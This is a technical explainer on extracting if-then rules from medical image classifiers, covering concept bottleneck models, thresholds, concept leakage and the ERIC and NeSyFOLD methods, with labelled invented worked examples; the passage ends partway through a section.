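# Extracting logical rules from medical image classifiers and checking them against clinical criteria

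## What it means to extract rules from a medical image classifier

Rule extraction means describing a trained neural network with if-then rules that a person can read. In medical imaging, the network assigns a diagnosis to an image, such as a photograph of a mole or a microscope image of a blood cell, and the rules refer to features a doctor would recognise in it. One such rule is "if a lesion has a blue-white veil, then it is melanoma", where a blue-white veil is a hazy bluish patch over part of a pigmented skin lesion and melanoma is a dangerous skin cancer. Researchers extract these rules to learn what a network bases its diagnoses on and to compare this with doctors' written criteria.

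### Networks, concepts, rules and criteria

A medical image classifier, here called the *network*, takes in an image as a grid of numbers, several for each pixel, and outputs a diagnosis. It multiplies and sums these numbers through many layers of small computing units until the last layer produces a score for each possible diagnosis, and the highest score determines the output. Training adjusts the multipliers, or weights, until the outputs match the known diagnoses of a large collection of example images. The network need not be given any clinical findings. Hayashi (2019), in *The Right Direction Needed to Develop White-Box Deep Learning in Radiology*, describes a system for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) whose developers supplied only images and severity grades, without defining the features that justify a grade. Those features are also hard to recover from the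 weights because, as Craven (1996) explains in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, a meaningful feature often corresponds to a pattern across many internal units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns.

A *concept* is a finding with a clinical name that an observer can mark present or absent in an image. Examples are blue-white veil and atypical pigment network, which is an irregular brown mesh in the skin ("network" here is a dermatological term, unrelated to neural networks). *Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a training collection of skin images that board-certified dermatologists annotated for 48 concepts. Software that detects concepts usually produces a score between 0 and 1, which a threshold then converts to present or absent. This step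 is called binarisation. A *literal* is a concept or its negation used as a condition in a rule, such as "blue-white veil" or "no blue-white veil".

A *rule set* is a collection of if-then rules over concepts that together give a diagnosis. A rule applies when all its conditions hold. In a rule set for melanoma, an image is classified as melanoma if at least one melanoma rule applies, and a default ("otherwise, not melanoma") covers images that match no rule. Some rule sets also include counting conditions, such as "at least two of a, b and c", which is shorthand for three alternatives: a and b, a and c, or b and c. A rule set trained to imitate a network's outputs is a *surrogate*, a simpler model that stands in for the network.

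Diagnostic criteria are the written conditions under which doctors make a diagnosis. They exist independently of any network, and many are already nearly in the form of a rule set. *Radiology Guideline-derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support* (2026) converts radiology guidelines into conditions joined by AND, OR, NOT and "at least k of", with each numerical threshold as a separate condition. It also labels each rule by whether it determines, supports or rules out its outcome, because guidelines contain much evidence that does not strictly imply an outcome.

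### Four answers for every image

An image can thus have four diagnoses: the network's output, the result of the extracted rules, the result of applying the written criteria, and the *reference diagnosis*, which is whatever the study accepts as correct, such as a biopsy result. The reference diagnosis can be unreliable. *Diagnostic Rule Extraction Using Neural Networks* (Schetinin and Brazhnikov, 2000) tested rules for predicting complications after abdominal surgery on 118 cases that several doctors had assessed. The error rate was 12%, and the paper attributes most of the errors to the doctors' use of different criteria.

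Three measures compare the four diagnoses. *Accuracy* is the share of images on which a model, either the network or the rule set, gives the reference diagnosis. *Fidelity* is the share on which the rule set and the network give the same diagnosis. Both definitions are standard and appear in the review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023). *Criteria agreement* is the share on which a model gives the same diagnosis as the written criteria.

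An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose the extracted rule set is a single rule, "if there is a blue-white veil, then melanoma; otherwise, not melanoma", and the written criteria for melanoma require at least two of three findings: blue-white veil, atypical pigment network and irregular streaks. The table groups 100 images by their findings and gives the four answers for each group.

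| Images | Findings | Reference | Network | Rule set | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | veil and at least one other | melanoma | melanoma | melanoma | melanoma |
| 13 | veil only | melanoma | melanoma | melanoma | not |
| 3 | veil only | not | melanoma | melanoma | not |
| 2 | veil only | not | not | melanoma | not |
| 5 | both others, no veil | melanoma | not | not | melanoma |
| 5 | both others, no veil | not | not | not | melanoma |
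| 60 | at most one other, no veil | not | not | not | not |

The rule set differs from the network on 2 of the 100 images (98% fidelity), from the reference diagnosis on 10 (90% accuracy) and from the clinical criteria on 28 (72% criteria agreement). Because fidelity is so high, the poor match to the criteria comes mostly from the network, which itself differs from them on 26 images. On 18 of those 26, the network gives the reference diagnosis and the criteria do not, so a departure from the criteria is not necessarily an error.

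The opposite pattern, good accuracy with weaker fidelity, appeared in an early experiment. In *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1995) extracted decision trees, which are rule sets written as branching questions. On a task of recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where gene copying begins), the network was 90.6% accurate and the tree 87.6%, but the two agreed on only 85.7% of test cases. Since the task has two possible answers, these figures imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on nearly 6% of cases. On those cases, anyone who took the tree for a description of the network would have credited the network with correct answers it did not give.

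### Where the rules come from

Identical rule sets can relate to a network in quite different ways, depending on how researchers obtained them. The usual terms for these methods go back to Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), which sorted the methods by how much of the network's interior they use.

*Pedagogical* methods treat the network as a black box, collect its outputs for many inputs, and train a rule learner on those pairs. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, Trepan, works this way. An ordinary tree learner runs short of data towards the bottom of the tree, where each branch holds only a few training examples. Trepan generates additional inputs that satisfy the conditions along the branch and runs the network on them. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, this meant that every split was based on at least 1,000 cases. The same procedure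 would work on any opaque model, but a network that takes pixels can classify a combination of concepts, such as "veil present, streaks absent", only if there is an image of it.

*Decompositional* methods derive rules from a network's weights. Craven gives a minimal example, a single unit with five yes-or-no inputs whose weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. The unit switches on when the weights of the inputs that are present sum to more than 9. If inputs 1 and 2 are present and input 5 is absent, the sum is at least 10 whatever the other inputs are, so "1 and 2 and not 5" is a valid rule. Together with "1 and 3 and not 5" and "1 and 2 and 3", it reproduces the unit exactly. In a network with several layers, rules are derived for each unit and then chained together. This requires treating every internal unit as either on or off, which real units only approximate. According to *Towards Interpretable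 ANNs* (2020), decompositional rules generally describe a network more accurately than pedagogical ones, but the methods have computational and scaling problems when the network is large. The literature also includes "eclectic" methods, which *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) describes as combinations of the two approaches.

Researchers can also build the rules into the network from the start. In the design of Gao and colleagues, one part of the network predicts concepts from the image and rounds them to 0 or 1. Further layers then compute AND and OR over these values, and a last step adds up the weights of the rules that apply. In these later layers, the rules are the network's actual computation rather than an approximation of it. The part that predicts concepts from pixels is still an ordinary neural network, as hard to interpret as any other. Designs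 that mix symbols and networks are now more common than extraction from finished networks. In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) reviewed 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 and counted 123 such hybrids, 79 studies of extraction from finished networks, and 71 in which researchers injected symbolic knowledge during training.

Extracting rules from a network differs from learning them directly from data. C4.5, a standard tree learner of the 1990s, builds a tree from patients' findings and diagnoses. That tree describes the patients and is no evidence about any network. Craven and Shavlik compared the two approaches on heart-disease records from 303 patients. Their network reached 84.5% accuracy and C4.5 reached 71.0%, while the tree that Trepan extracted from the network reached 81.8%, with a fidelity of 94.1%. Trepan's trees can use "at least m of n" conditions,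 which C4.5 lacks, but this does not account for the gap, because a second tree learner with such conditions reached only 74.6%. Most of the gain seems to have come from learning from the network instead of from the raw records. Direct learning from data is still in use. *NeRD* (2026), for example, first induces diagnostic rules over clinical concepts from data, then condenses the rules that apply to a given image into a short chain of reasoning.

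### From tables of findings to pixels

Medicine was among the first applications of rule extraction. Hayashi traces the technique to work on medical problems by Gallant and by Saito and Nakano, who published in 1988. Craven describes Saito and Nakano's method as a search through possible AND-rules. To test a rule, the program switched on the findings that the rule required, left everything else off, and checked that the network gave the diagnosis. Then it switched on the findings that the rule excluded and checked that the diagnosis went away. The number of candidate rules made the search difficult. Each finding can appear in a rule as present, appear as absent, or not appear at all, so *n* findings allow 3ⁿ rules, or about 8 × 10²² for 48 skin concepts. Saito and Nakano therefore limited the length of the rules and tried only combinations that occurred in their training data. As a result,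 some accepted rules were too general to match the network.

Work on small medical tables continued for decades. Schetinin and Brazhnikov trained a tiny network on 18 cases of two diseases that can be hard to tell apart, infective endocarditis (an infection of the heart's inner lining) and systemic lupus. They reduced 24 candidate findings to eight and printed the result as a table that a doctor could use without a computer. They report no disagreement with the doctors' conclusions on about 120 further cases. *Extracting Symbolic Rules for Medical Diagnosis Problem* (Kamruzzaman, 2010) reduces a breast-cancer network to one rule, which classifies a tumour as benign if clump thickness, bare nuclei and mitosis are all below set values, and as malignant otherwise. The rule was 96.28% accurate on 349 test cases, the same as the network. Kamruzzaman does not report how often the rule and the network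 agreed (fidelity), and they could be equally accurate while making errors on different patients.

In these studies, people had already turned what they saw into named features. For example, "clump thickness" was a column in the table because someone had graded it under a microscope. An image network starts from pixels, which make poor symbols for rules because a condition like "pixel 312 is dark" has no medical meaning and stops being true when the camera moves. Hayashi's review describes attempts to extract rules from pixels anyway, using a well-known collection of small images of handwritten digits. One method produced rules with 784 conditions each, one for every pixel. A later method needed 65 rules averaging 11.1 conditions and was 97.16% accurate. Its rules were much shorter, but their conditions were still about pixels. Current work on medical images therefore puts concepts between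 the pixels and the rules.

### What clinicians and regulators want from rules

Hayashi reports complaints from radiology, pathology and ophthalmology that networks give accurate results without medical reasons, which makes the results hard to interpret and take responsibility for. If rules were expressed in terms of named findings, a doctor could check them against the image. Rules can also be used to check that a network's overall logic is as expected, a use that *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) lists for rule extraction. Stan and colleagues found few studies with human subjects, so it is less clear how much doctors gain from such rules in practice.

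Regulators have addressed the subject in general terms. On 13 June 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles it had drawn up with its Canadian and British counterparts (Tazbaz, 2024, *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*). The document defines a model's "logic" as "information about how an output or result was reached", or the basis for a decision, and "explainability" as the degree to which a person can understand an explanation of that logic. According to the document, providing the logic is valuable when it is "available and easily understood", because it helps people assess a device's output critically when they make decisions about care.

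Gao and colleagues cite these principles as a motive for their work and take "logic" to mean the decision rules underlying a model's predictions. The regulators' wording is looser. It does not mention rules, and another kind of explanation could plausibly satisfy it. The principles are also "considerations", not requirements, and they do not specify how closely an explanation must match the model.

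## Turning images into true-or-false concepts

To apply a rule such as "if there is a blue-white veil, then melanoma" to an image, software must first mark the veil as present or absent. A mistake at this step carries over into every rule that mentions the veil. Researchers get these marks from a predictor trained on expert annotations, from a direction in the internal signals of a trained network, or from one of the network's own pattern detectors, which they name afterwards.

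### Concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model* is a network with two parts. The concept predictor gives each concept a score between 0 and 1 based on the pixels. The head predicts the diagnosis from those scores alone. Each training image needs a diagnosis and a label for every concept. For example, *Coherent Concept-based Explanations in Medical Image* (Patrício, Neves and Teixeira, 2023) combined two public collections into 1,027 skin images with labels for eight findings, including blue-white veil and irregular streaks.

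There are three ways to train the two parts, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020 according to Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. In independent training, the head learns from the experts' labels and never sees the predictor's scores. In sequential training, the predictor learns first and the head then learns from its scores. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

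λ × (concept error) + (diagnosis error),

where λ sets how much the concepts count. If λ is zero, nothing ties the scores to their names and the model is an ordinary network.

A concept predictor can also supply symbols for a separate network that has no bottleneck. In that case, the symbols describe the image but are not evidence that the network represents the same findings internally.

### Directions in a finished network

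A network trained only on diagnoses has no concept scores, but its internal layers may still contain information about the concepts. Each unit in a layer produces a number, called an activation, for each image, so a layer with 500 units represents an image as a point in a 500-dimensional space. To find a *concept activation vector*, researchers collect images with and without the concept, record their activations, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The vector is the direction that leads most directly from one group to the other.

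Many medical findings are measurements, and for these there is a regression form. Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, applied it to a network that detects breast cancer in tissue images. The method needs about 30 or more images on which someone has measured the concept, such as the area of the cell nuclei. It then fits

c(x) = v · Φ(x) + error,

where c(x) is the measured value for image x, Φ(x) is the list of activations and v is the *regression concept vector*. Because some layers have millions of activations, Graziani and colleagues first reduce each of a layer's maps to its average or maximum. For a new image, v · Φ(x) gives a concept score that a threshold can turn into a symbol.

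R² measures how well the fit predicts unseen images, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. In the deepest layer that Graziani and colleagues tested, R² reached 0.60 for nuclear area and 0.63 to 0.70 for three measures of nuclear texture. They dropped two other shape measures because their R² values were low and unstable. A low R² rules out only a linear encoding of the concept in that layer. The network could still encode the concept in another layer or in a more complicated form.

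### Single filters

The usual networks for images consist largely of *filters*, small grids of weights that slide across the image or the output of an earlier layer. Each filter produces a map of how strongly its pattern occurs at each position. The map's average or maximum gives one number per image, and a threshold turns that number into a true-or-false symbol. ERIC, a program that extracts rules from filters, uses a separate threshold for each one. Researchers then look at the images and regions where the filter responds most and choose a name for the symbol.

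In *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Hou, Xu and Chen (2024) compared single filters and concept activation vectors with their own design, a network trained so that each concept has its own axis in one layer. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it (50% is guessing). Their design had the highest average AUC on both collections of skin images, at 77.4% and 78.1%, but it still ranked more than a fifth of such pairs in the wrong order on average.

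### How a threshold can change the rule

Binarisation compares a score *s* with a threshold *t*:

b = 1 (present) if s ≥ t, and b = 0 (absent) if s < t.

The invented example below has five images, with scores for atypical pigment network and irregular streaks. The threshold for streaks stays at 0.5, and the last three columns show the results for three thresholds for atypical network.

| Image | Atypical network score | Streaks score | Network's diagnosis | t = 0.25 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.7 |
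|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | melanoma | present | present | present |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | melanoma | present | present | present |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | not | present | present | absent |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | not | present | absent | absent |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | not | absent | absent | absent |

With a threshold of 0.7, the rule "if atypical network, then melanoma" reproduces all five diagnoses. With 0.5, that rule fails on image 3, and the shortest rule that works is "if atypical network and irregular streaks, then melanoma". With 0.25, no rule over these two concepts works, because images 1, 2 and 4 have the same symbols and different diagnoses. The classifier is the same in all three cases, so whether it appears to require streaks depends on the threshold the researcher chose.

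A common default threshold is 0.5. Researchers can also pick the threshold that best matches the experts' annotations, or the one that gives the most faithful or shortest rules. These goals can conflict. If dermatologists see an atypical network in image 3, a threshold of 0.7 simplifies the rule by changing what "atypical network" means.

Gao and colleagues instead build the rounding into training. Rounding normally blocks learning because a small change in a score usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, which gives the training procedure no signal for adjusting the weights. Their network computes its diagnosis from the rounded values, but training adjusts its weights as if the scores had not been rounded. The later layers therefore learn from the same symbols that appear in the rules.

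### Grades and exclusive values

Some findings have more than two possible values. Radiologists describe breast lesions with BI-RADS, a standard vocabulary and risk scale. A lesion's margin can be circumscribed, indistinct or spiculated, among other values, and the risk grades include 2, 3, 4A, 4B, 4C and 5. In Zhong, Wang and colleagues' *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026), the system's first-ranked grade had a mean accuracy of 0.285, but most errors fell in neighbouring grades, such as 3 or 4B for a 4A lesion.

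How a grade is converted into true-or-false concepts determines how much such a near miss matters. With one concept per grade, mistaking 4A for 4B makes "grade 4A" false and "grade 4B" true, so a rule that requires 4A fails just as it would if the system had predicted 5. With cumulative concepts, such as "at least 4A" and "at least 4B", the same mistake changes only "at least 4B". Cumulative concepts also suit written criteria, which often set a minimum.

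Other findings have mutually exclusive values, such as a pigment network, which is absent, typical or atypical. Patrício and colleagues code "typical" and "atypical" as separate concepts, which allows four combinations for three possible states. If both scores pass their thresholds, the network is labelled both typical and atypical, and rules for melanoma and for a harmless mole may both apply. Scoring all three states and choosing the highest prevents this. With separate concepts, "no atypical pigment network" also covers lesions with a typical network as well as lesions with none.

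### Rare concepts

A predictor can have high accuracy on a rare finding and still miss most cases of it. Suppose that 20 of 400 skin images show an ulcer:

| | Predicted present | Predicted absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulcer present | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Ulcer absent | 4 | 376 | 380 |

The predictor classifies 380 images correctly, for an accuracy of 95%, but it detects only 4 of the 20 ulcers. A predictor that always predicted "absent" would have the same accuracy. The F1 score, which combines the share of ulcers found (20%) with the share of positive predictions that are correct (50%), is only 29%. The gap between accuracy and F1 is smaller in real results from Gao and colleagues, who report an average concept accuracy of 92.8% and an F1 of 52.4% on photographs of skin disease.

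A concept may be missing from the extracted rules because the network doesn't use it or because the concept predictor detects it poorly. If the predictor marks an ulcer in 8 of 400 images and is wrong in half of those, the rule learner will probably leave ulcers out. Someone who compares the rules with clinical criteria may then conclude that the network doesn't use ulcers, when the predictor's errors caused the omission.

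Researchers usually drop very rare concepts before training. Of the 48 concepts in one collection of skin images, Hou and colleagues kept the 22 that had at least 50 images, so the other 26 could not appear in any explanation. Even 50 images are few, because with 15% of the collection set aside for testing, a concept with 50 images has only seven or eight test images.

### How concept leakage works

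*Concept leakage* is information about the diagnosis that passes through concept scores without being part of the concept's meaning. For example, a jointly trained predictor might give veil scores of 0.62 to a melanoma and 0.58 to a benign lesion when both have a blue-white veil. Both scores count as correct because they are above 0.5. But a head that computes 100 × (score − 0.60) gets +2 for the melanoma and −2 for the benign lesion, which the usual conversion turns into melanoma probabilities of 88% and 12%. The diagnosis then depends on a small difference in veil scores that comes from something else in the pixels, and a rule about whether the veil is present cannot express it.

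Joint training encourages this because it adds little to the concept error. The usual error for a concept that is present is −ln(score), which is 0.48 for a score of 0.62 and 0.54 for 0.58. By the same formula, the diagnosis error falls from 0.69 for a coin-toss prediction to 0.13. A larger λ pushes both scores towards 1, but scores of 0.99 and 0.95 are just as far apart and can carry the same signal.

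Parisini and colleagues show the effect in a toy task with two concepts, whose correct answer is "concept 1 or concept 2". With a low λ, the scores for concept 1 followed the answer more closely than they followed concept 1. With a moderate λ, concept accuracy was essentially the same as in a model without leakage, but the scores still varied with concept 2 and with the answer.

High diagnostic accuracy is weak evidence that a long list of soft concept scores means what its names suggest, because enough random concepts can also separate the diagnoses. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) considers networks that describe each image by *d* numbers. It shows mathematically that if a linear boundary can separate the diagnoses in that description, a number of random concepts proportional to *d* will very probably preserve the separation. The paper uses this result to argue for spreading concepts over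 a hierarchy of smaller decisions.

Leakage can also increase when the scores take on information that the rest of the model cannot supply. When Parisini and colleagues removed some of the concepts that a task required, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. It also rose in seven of nine comparisons when the correct answer depended on combinations of concepts that a linear head could not represent.

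### What binary values prevent and what they cost

Rounding turns 0.62 and 0.58 into the same value, 1. With three binary concepts, the head can receive only eight different inputs. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an "ad-hoc Information Bottleneck", meaning an externally imposed limit on how much information can reach the head.

Some leakage can remain after rounding if the predictor and the head train together. The predictor can mark the veil as absent in benign lesions that have one, so its errors give the head information about the diagnosis. Independent training does not reward these errors, because the predictor never receives a signal from the diagnosis. Parisini and colleagues use the term *hard* only for models that have both binary values and independent training.

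The effect of binary concepts on accuracy varies. In Gao and colleagues' comparison on skin photographs, a plain model with binary concepts reached 73.5% diagnostic accuracy and one with soft scores reached 76.4%, a gap no larger than the variation between test runs. On photographs from another collection, the binary model did slightly better, at 63.8% against 62.4%. This would be expected if some of the soft model's advantage came from details specific to the original images.

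A larger cost appears when the concept list is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues trained heads directly on expert annotations of skin lesions, with no image involved. With all 18 annotated findings, the head separated benign from malignant lesions with 99.9% accuracy, and with ten findings 84.0%. No rule set over the ten could be expected to do much better. (The 99.9% is suspiciously high for skin findings, and may mean that the annotators knew the diagnosis.)

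### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy does not reveal leakage, so several papers in 2025 and 2026 measured it separately. Parisini and colleagues use mutual information, I(a; b), which is the amount by which knowing *a* reduces uncertainty about *b*. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for one concept is

CTL = max(0, [I(score; diagnosis) − I(true concept; diagnosis)] / H(diagnosis)),

where H(diagnosis) is the total uncertainty about the diagnosis. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the score for a model is the average over its concepts.

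For example, suppose that half of all lesions have a veil, half are melanomas, and the two are unrelated. The true concept then gives no information about the diagnosis. Suppose also that the score is 0.62 for melanomas with a veil, 0.58 for benign lesions with a veil, and 0.10 for all other lesions. The score then determines the diagnosis for every lesion with a veil, which removes half of the uncertainty, so the CTL is 0.5. A companion measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), applies the same idea to the information that concepts carry about each other.

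Parisini and colleagues checked the leakage scores by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. If the head relies on the concepts alone, this should not reduce accuracy. In one test with computer-generated shapes, two models had perfect concept and task accuracy. When given the true values, one did as well as a head trained on true concepts, and the other scored 67 percentage points lower. Across many models, CTL correlated strongly with this drop in accuracy on the shapes (r = 0.84) and moderately on skin lesions (r = 0.49). For hard models, both leakage scores were close to zero.

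Researchers have not yet agreed on a single measure of leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks the concepts from least to most related to the label, then tests whether the learned concepts predict the label better than the true ones do. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose another information-based measure, but they validated it mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it.

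A low score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers. A third design, ECBM, scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept scores do not explain the prediction even though they do not leak. Each figure comes from a single training run.

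*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is not always a defect, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and an accurate model needs a way to use information outside the list. The paper calls leakage benign if the additional information is kept separate from the part of the representation that changes when a user corrects a concept. On a bird-recognition task with only 22 of 112 concepts, a model with 500 extra unnamed channels reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for a non-leaky model. The two models detected concepts about equally well, and the leaky model still improved when users corrected its concepts.

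This is a good argument for models that people correct by hand. It helps much less with rule extraction, because information that passes through the unnamed channels has no name to use in a rule. Rules over the 22 concepts could completely describe the non-leaky model's head, but they would leave out much of what makes the leaky model more accurate.

### Location, name and use

Researchers name a filter by interpreting where and when it responds. Suppose that a filter responds at the base of the lung in chest X-rays of patients with pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. It may detect the fluid, or it may detect the blurred edge of the diaphragm or a drainage tube, which appear in the same region and often in the same patients. A map of the filter's responses shows where it responds, but not which of these features it detects. To support the name "effusion", researchers need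 images in which the features appear separately, such as fluid without a tube and a tube after the fluid has gone.

Patrício and colleagues note that even filters trained for a named concept often respond in places where the finding is not visible. They therefore add a penalty for responses outside the outline of the lesion. This keeps the filter from using rulers or hairs on the surrounding skin, but a veil and streaks can lie within the same outline, and the penalty does not stop a filter for one from responding to the other.

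Even a correctly named concept may play no part in the diagnosis. R² and AUC show that a concept can be *decoded*, or read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. For example, a network may encode the age of a patient's skin because age affects many visual patterns, yet give it no weight in the diagnosis.

Graziani and colleagues test use by calculating how the network's output would change if the activations moved slightly along the concept vector. This quantity is the sensitivity:

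S(x) = v · ∂f(x)/∂Φ(x),

where f(x) is the output for image x. The TCAV score is the share of images in a class for which S is positive. Graziani and colleagues also use a relevance score that combines R² with the average sensitivity and its spread, scaled so that the strongest concept gets 1 or −1. In the breast-tissue network, nuclear area and one texture measure had similar R² in the deepest layer (0.60 and 0.64), but their relevance was 0.10 and −1. The network encoded both about equally well, and its output depended on them very differently.

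Sensitivity is hard to interpret when concepts occur together. In a simpler test on handwritten zeros and ones, the vectors for a digit's elongation and the length of its outline were 174 degrees apart, almost opposite. Any network sensitive to one direction will appear sensitive to the other, whichever property it relies on. Many signs of melanoma also tend to appear together, so they are likely to cause the same problem.

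A more direct test is to change a concept's value and measure the effect. Hou and colleagues replace an image's value for one concept with the value from another image and compare the diagnostic error before and after. If the error stays the same, the network was not using that value. Zhong and colleagues instead retrained their system without each group of descriptors. Removing the margin descriptors lowered the AUC for cancer the most, from 0.824 to 0.781. Because a retrained network can learn to compensate with other findings, this method shows how much a concept adds to the task, while swapping values in a fixed network shows whether that network depends on the concept.

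## Extracting rules from a network that is already trained

Once every image has a set of true-or-false symbols, rules can be extracted from a table in which each row lists an image's symbols and the network's diagnosis. A rule learner searches the table for conditions on the symbols that reproduce the diagnoses. The symbols can be concepts from a separate predictor or filters inside the network, and the procedure is nearly the same in both cases.

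### A worked example with three concepts

Suppose a network has classified 1,000 skin images as melanoma or not, and a concept predictor has marked whether each image shows atypical pigment network (A), blue-white veil (B) and irregular streaks (S). All numbers in this example are invented. The table groups the images by the concepts present.

| Concepts present | Images | Network: melanoma | Network: not | Majority answer | Images with that answer |
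|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 500 | 20 | 480 | not | 480 |
| A | 120 | 18 | 102 | not | 102 |
| B | 60 | 45 | 15 | melanoma | 45 |
| S | 100 | 10 | 90 | not | 90 |
| A and B | 80 | 76 | 4 | melanoma | 76 |
| A and S | 70 | 56 | 14 | melanoma | 56 |
| B and S | 30 | 27 | 3 | melanoma | 27 |
| A, B and S | 40 | 40 | 0 | melanoma | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 292 | 708 | | 916 |

All images in a row have the same values of A, B and S, so a rule over these symbols must give them all the same answer. The rule agrees with the network most often if it gives the network's most common answer for each row. That answer is melanoma in five rows, so the rule has five alternatives, such as "B and not A and not S" for the images with only a veil. A formula made of alternatives that are each a list of conditions is in *disjunctive normal form*.

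The formula simplifies. All four combinations that include B have a melanoma majority, so A and S make no difference once a veil is present, and the four reduce to "B". The remaining alternative is "A and S and not B". Its last condition is unnecessary, because images with all three concepts already count as melanoma. The rule set is therefore

melanoma if B, or if A and S; otherwise, not melanoma.

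The rule set agrees with the network on 916 of the 1,000 images, a fidelity of 91.6%. Of the other 84 images, 36 are classified as melanoma only by the rule set and 48 only by the network. No rule set over these three concepts can do better on these images, because it must give the same label to every image with the same concept values. For instance, the network classifies 45 of the 60 images with only a veil as melanoma and 15 as not. Something in the pixels separates the two groups, such as a finding outside the list, the strength of the veil or a mistake by the concept predictor. The current concept values don't capture these differences, so higher fidelity would need more concepts or different thresholds.

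The reference diagnosis appears nowhere in the table, because fidelity only compares the rules with the network.

A full table is practical only for a few concepts. With 48 skin concepts there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations, and nearly all of them would have no images. Many methods therefore use a decision tree, which asks about one concept at a time and chooses each question by how well it separates the network's answers. A common measure of this is Gini impurity, which for two classes is

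G = 2p(1 − p),

where p is the share of images in a group that the network classifies as melanoma. G is 0 when the network gives the whole group the same answer and 0.5 when it splits the group evenly. The 1,000 images together have a G of 0.413. Dividing them by B lowers the weighted average of the two groups to 0.220, against 0.321 for A and 0.370 for S, so the tree asks about the veil first. Among the 790 images without a veil, A does slightly better than S (0.187 against 0.193). The tree asks about A next and then, if A is present, about S. The branches that end in melanoma give the same rule set as before.

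The first question alone gives the rule "if veil, then melanoma", which agrees with the network on 874 images. Adding the alternative "A and S" brings agreement on only 42 more. A researcher who limited the tree to one question would get a simpler rule with a fidelity of 87.4%, but it would not show that the network's answers sometimes depend on atypical network or streaks.

### ERIC

*ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020), short for "Extracting Relations Inferred from Convolutions", applies this idea to symbols from inside the network. It needs no concept labels or special training. It usually works on the last layer of filters, as follows.

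1. Run every training image through the network and record the map that each filter produces. VGG-16, the standard network design in most of the studies below, has 512 filters in this layer, and each map ends up as a 7-by-7 grid of numbers.
2. Reduce each map to its L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values in the grid. This gives one number, *a*, per filter and image.
3. For each filter, take the mean of *a* over the training set as the threshold θ. The filter counts as true for an image if *a* > θ and as false otherwise.
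4. Fit a decision tree that predicts the network's answers from the 512 symbols, with Gini impurity as the measure. Stop at a maximum depth, or when a branch would hold less than a set share of the images in the branch above it (1% in the main tests). Later versions also prune the tree, cutting back branches that fit only peculiarities of the training images.
5. Read each path through the tree as a rule. If the images at the end of a path have different answers, use the majority. Then merge rules where possible, so that "X and Y, then Z" and "X and not Y, then Z" become "X, then Z".

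The resulting rules use codes such as LW and SG, each of which stands for a filter. Townsend and colleagues named each filter by looking at the ten training images with the highest norm for that filter.

When the mean is used as a threshold, the meaning of a symbol depends on the mix of images in the training set. Suppose a filter's norm averages 10 on healthy images and 20 on diseased ones. If half the images are diseased, the threshold is 15 and separates the groups well. If only 5% are diseased, the threshold falls to 10.5, and a large share of the healthy images will probably lie above it, making the symbol much less useful.

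ERIC takes its symbols from the filters in a chosen layer and treats everything after that layer as a black box, learning its rules only from the network's final answers. The rules therefore show which filters are associated with which diagnosis, but not how the network computes the diagnosis from the filters or the filters' values from the pixels.

Townsend and colleagues tested the method on photographs of roads. They trained networks to distinguish three types of scene, covering all ten ways of choosing three from five types. The best settings were a tree depth of five and the last filter layer. With these settings, the rules were on average about 10 percentage points less accurate than the networks on validation images, with gaps ranging from 0.1 to 20.8 points. The rule sets had 25 to 36 rules. Deeper trees were more faithful to the networks but produced longer programs.

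One of the extracted rules was "crowd and no grass, then street". This rule would be poor in general, but the network was trained only on streets, desert roads and forest roads. The network and the rules made the same error on a forest photograph with people and no grass. Similarly, a network trained to separate one disease from healthy images can rely on any sign that differs between the two, even if many other diseases share it.

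### Other thresholds, rule learners and layers

NeSyFOLD, which Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, presented as an improvement on ERIC, also starts from the filters of the last layer. It uses the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, which gives more weight to strong responses in a few places. Its threshold depends on how much a filter's norm varies between images:

θ = 0.6 × mean + 0.7 × standard deviation.

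For a filter with a mean of 10, NeSyFOLD sets the threshold at 7.4 if the standard deviation is 2 and at 11.6 if it is 8, while ERIC would use 10 in both cases. NeSyFOLD also replaces the decision tree with a learner that produces general rules with exceptions. In the melanoma example, such a rule might be "melanoma if A, unless streaks and a veil are both absent".

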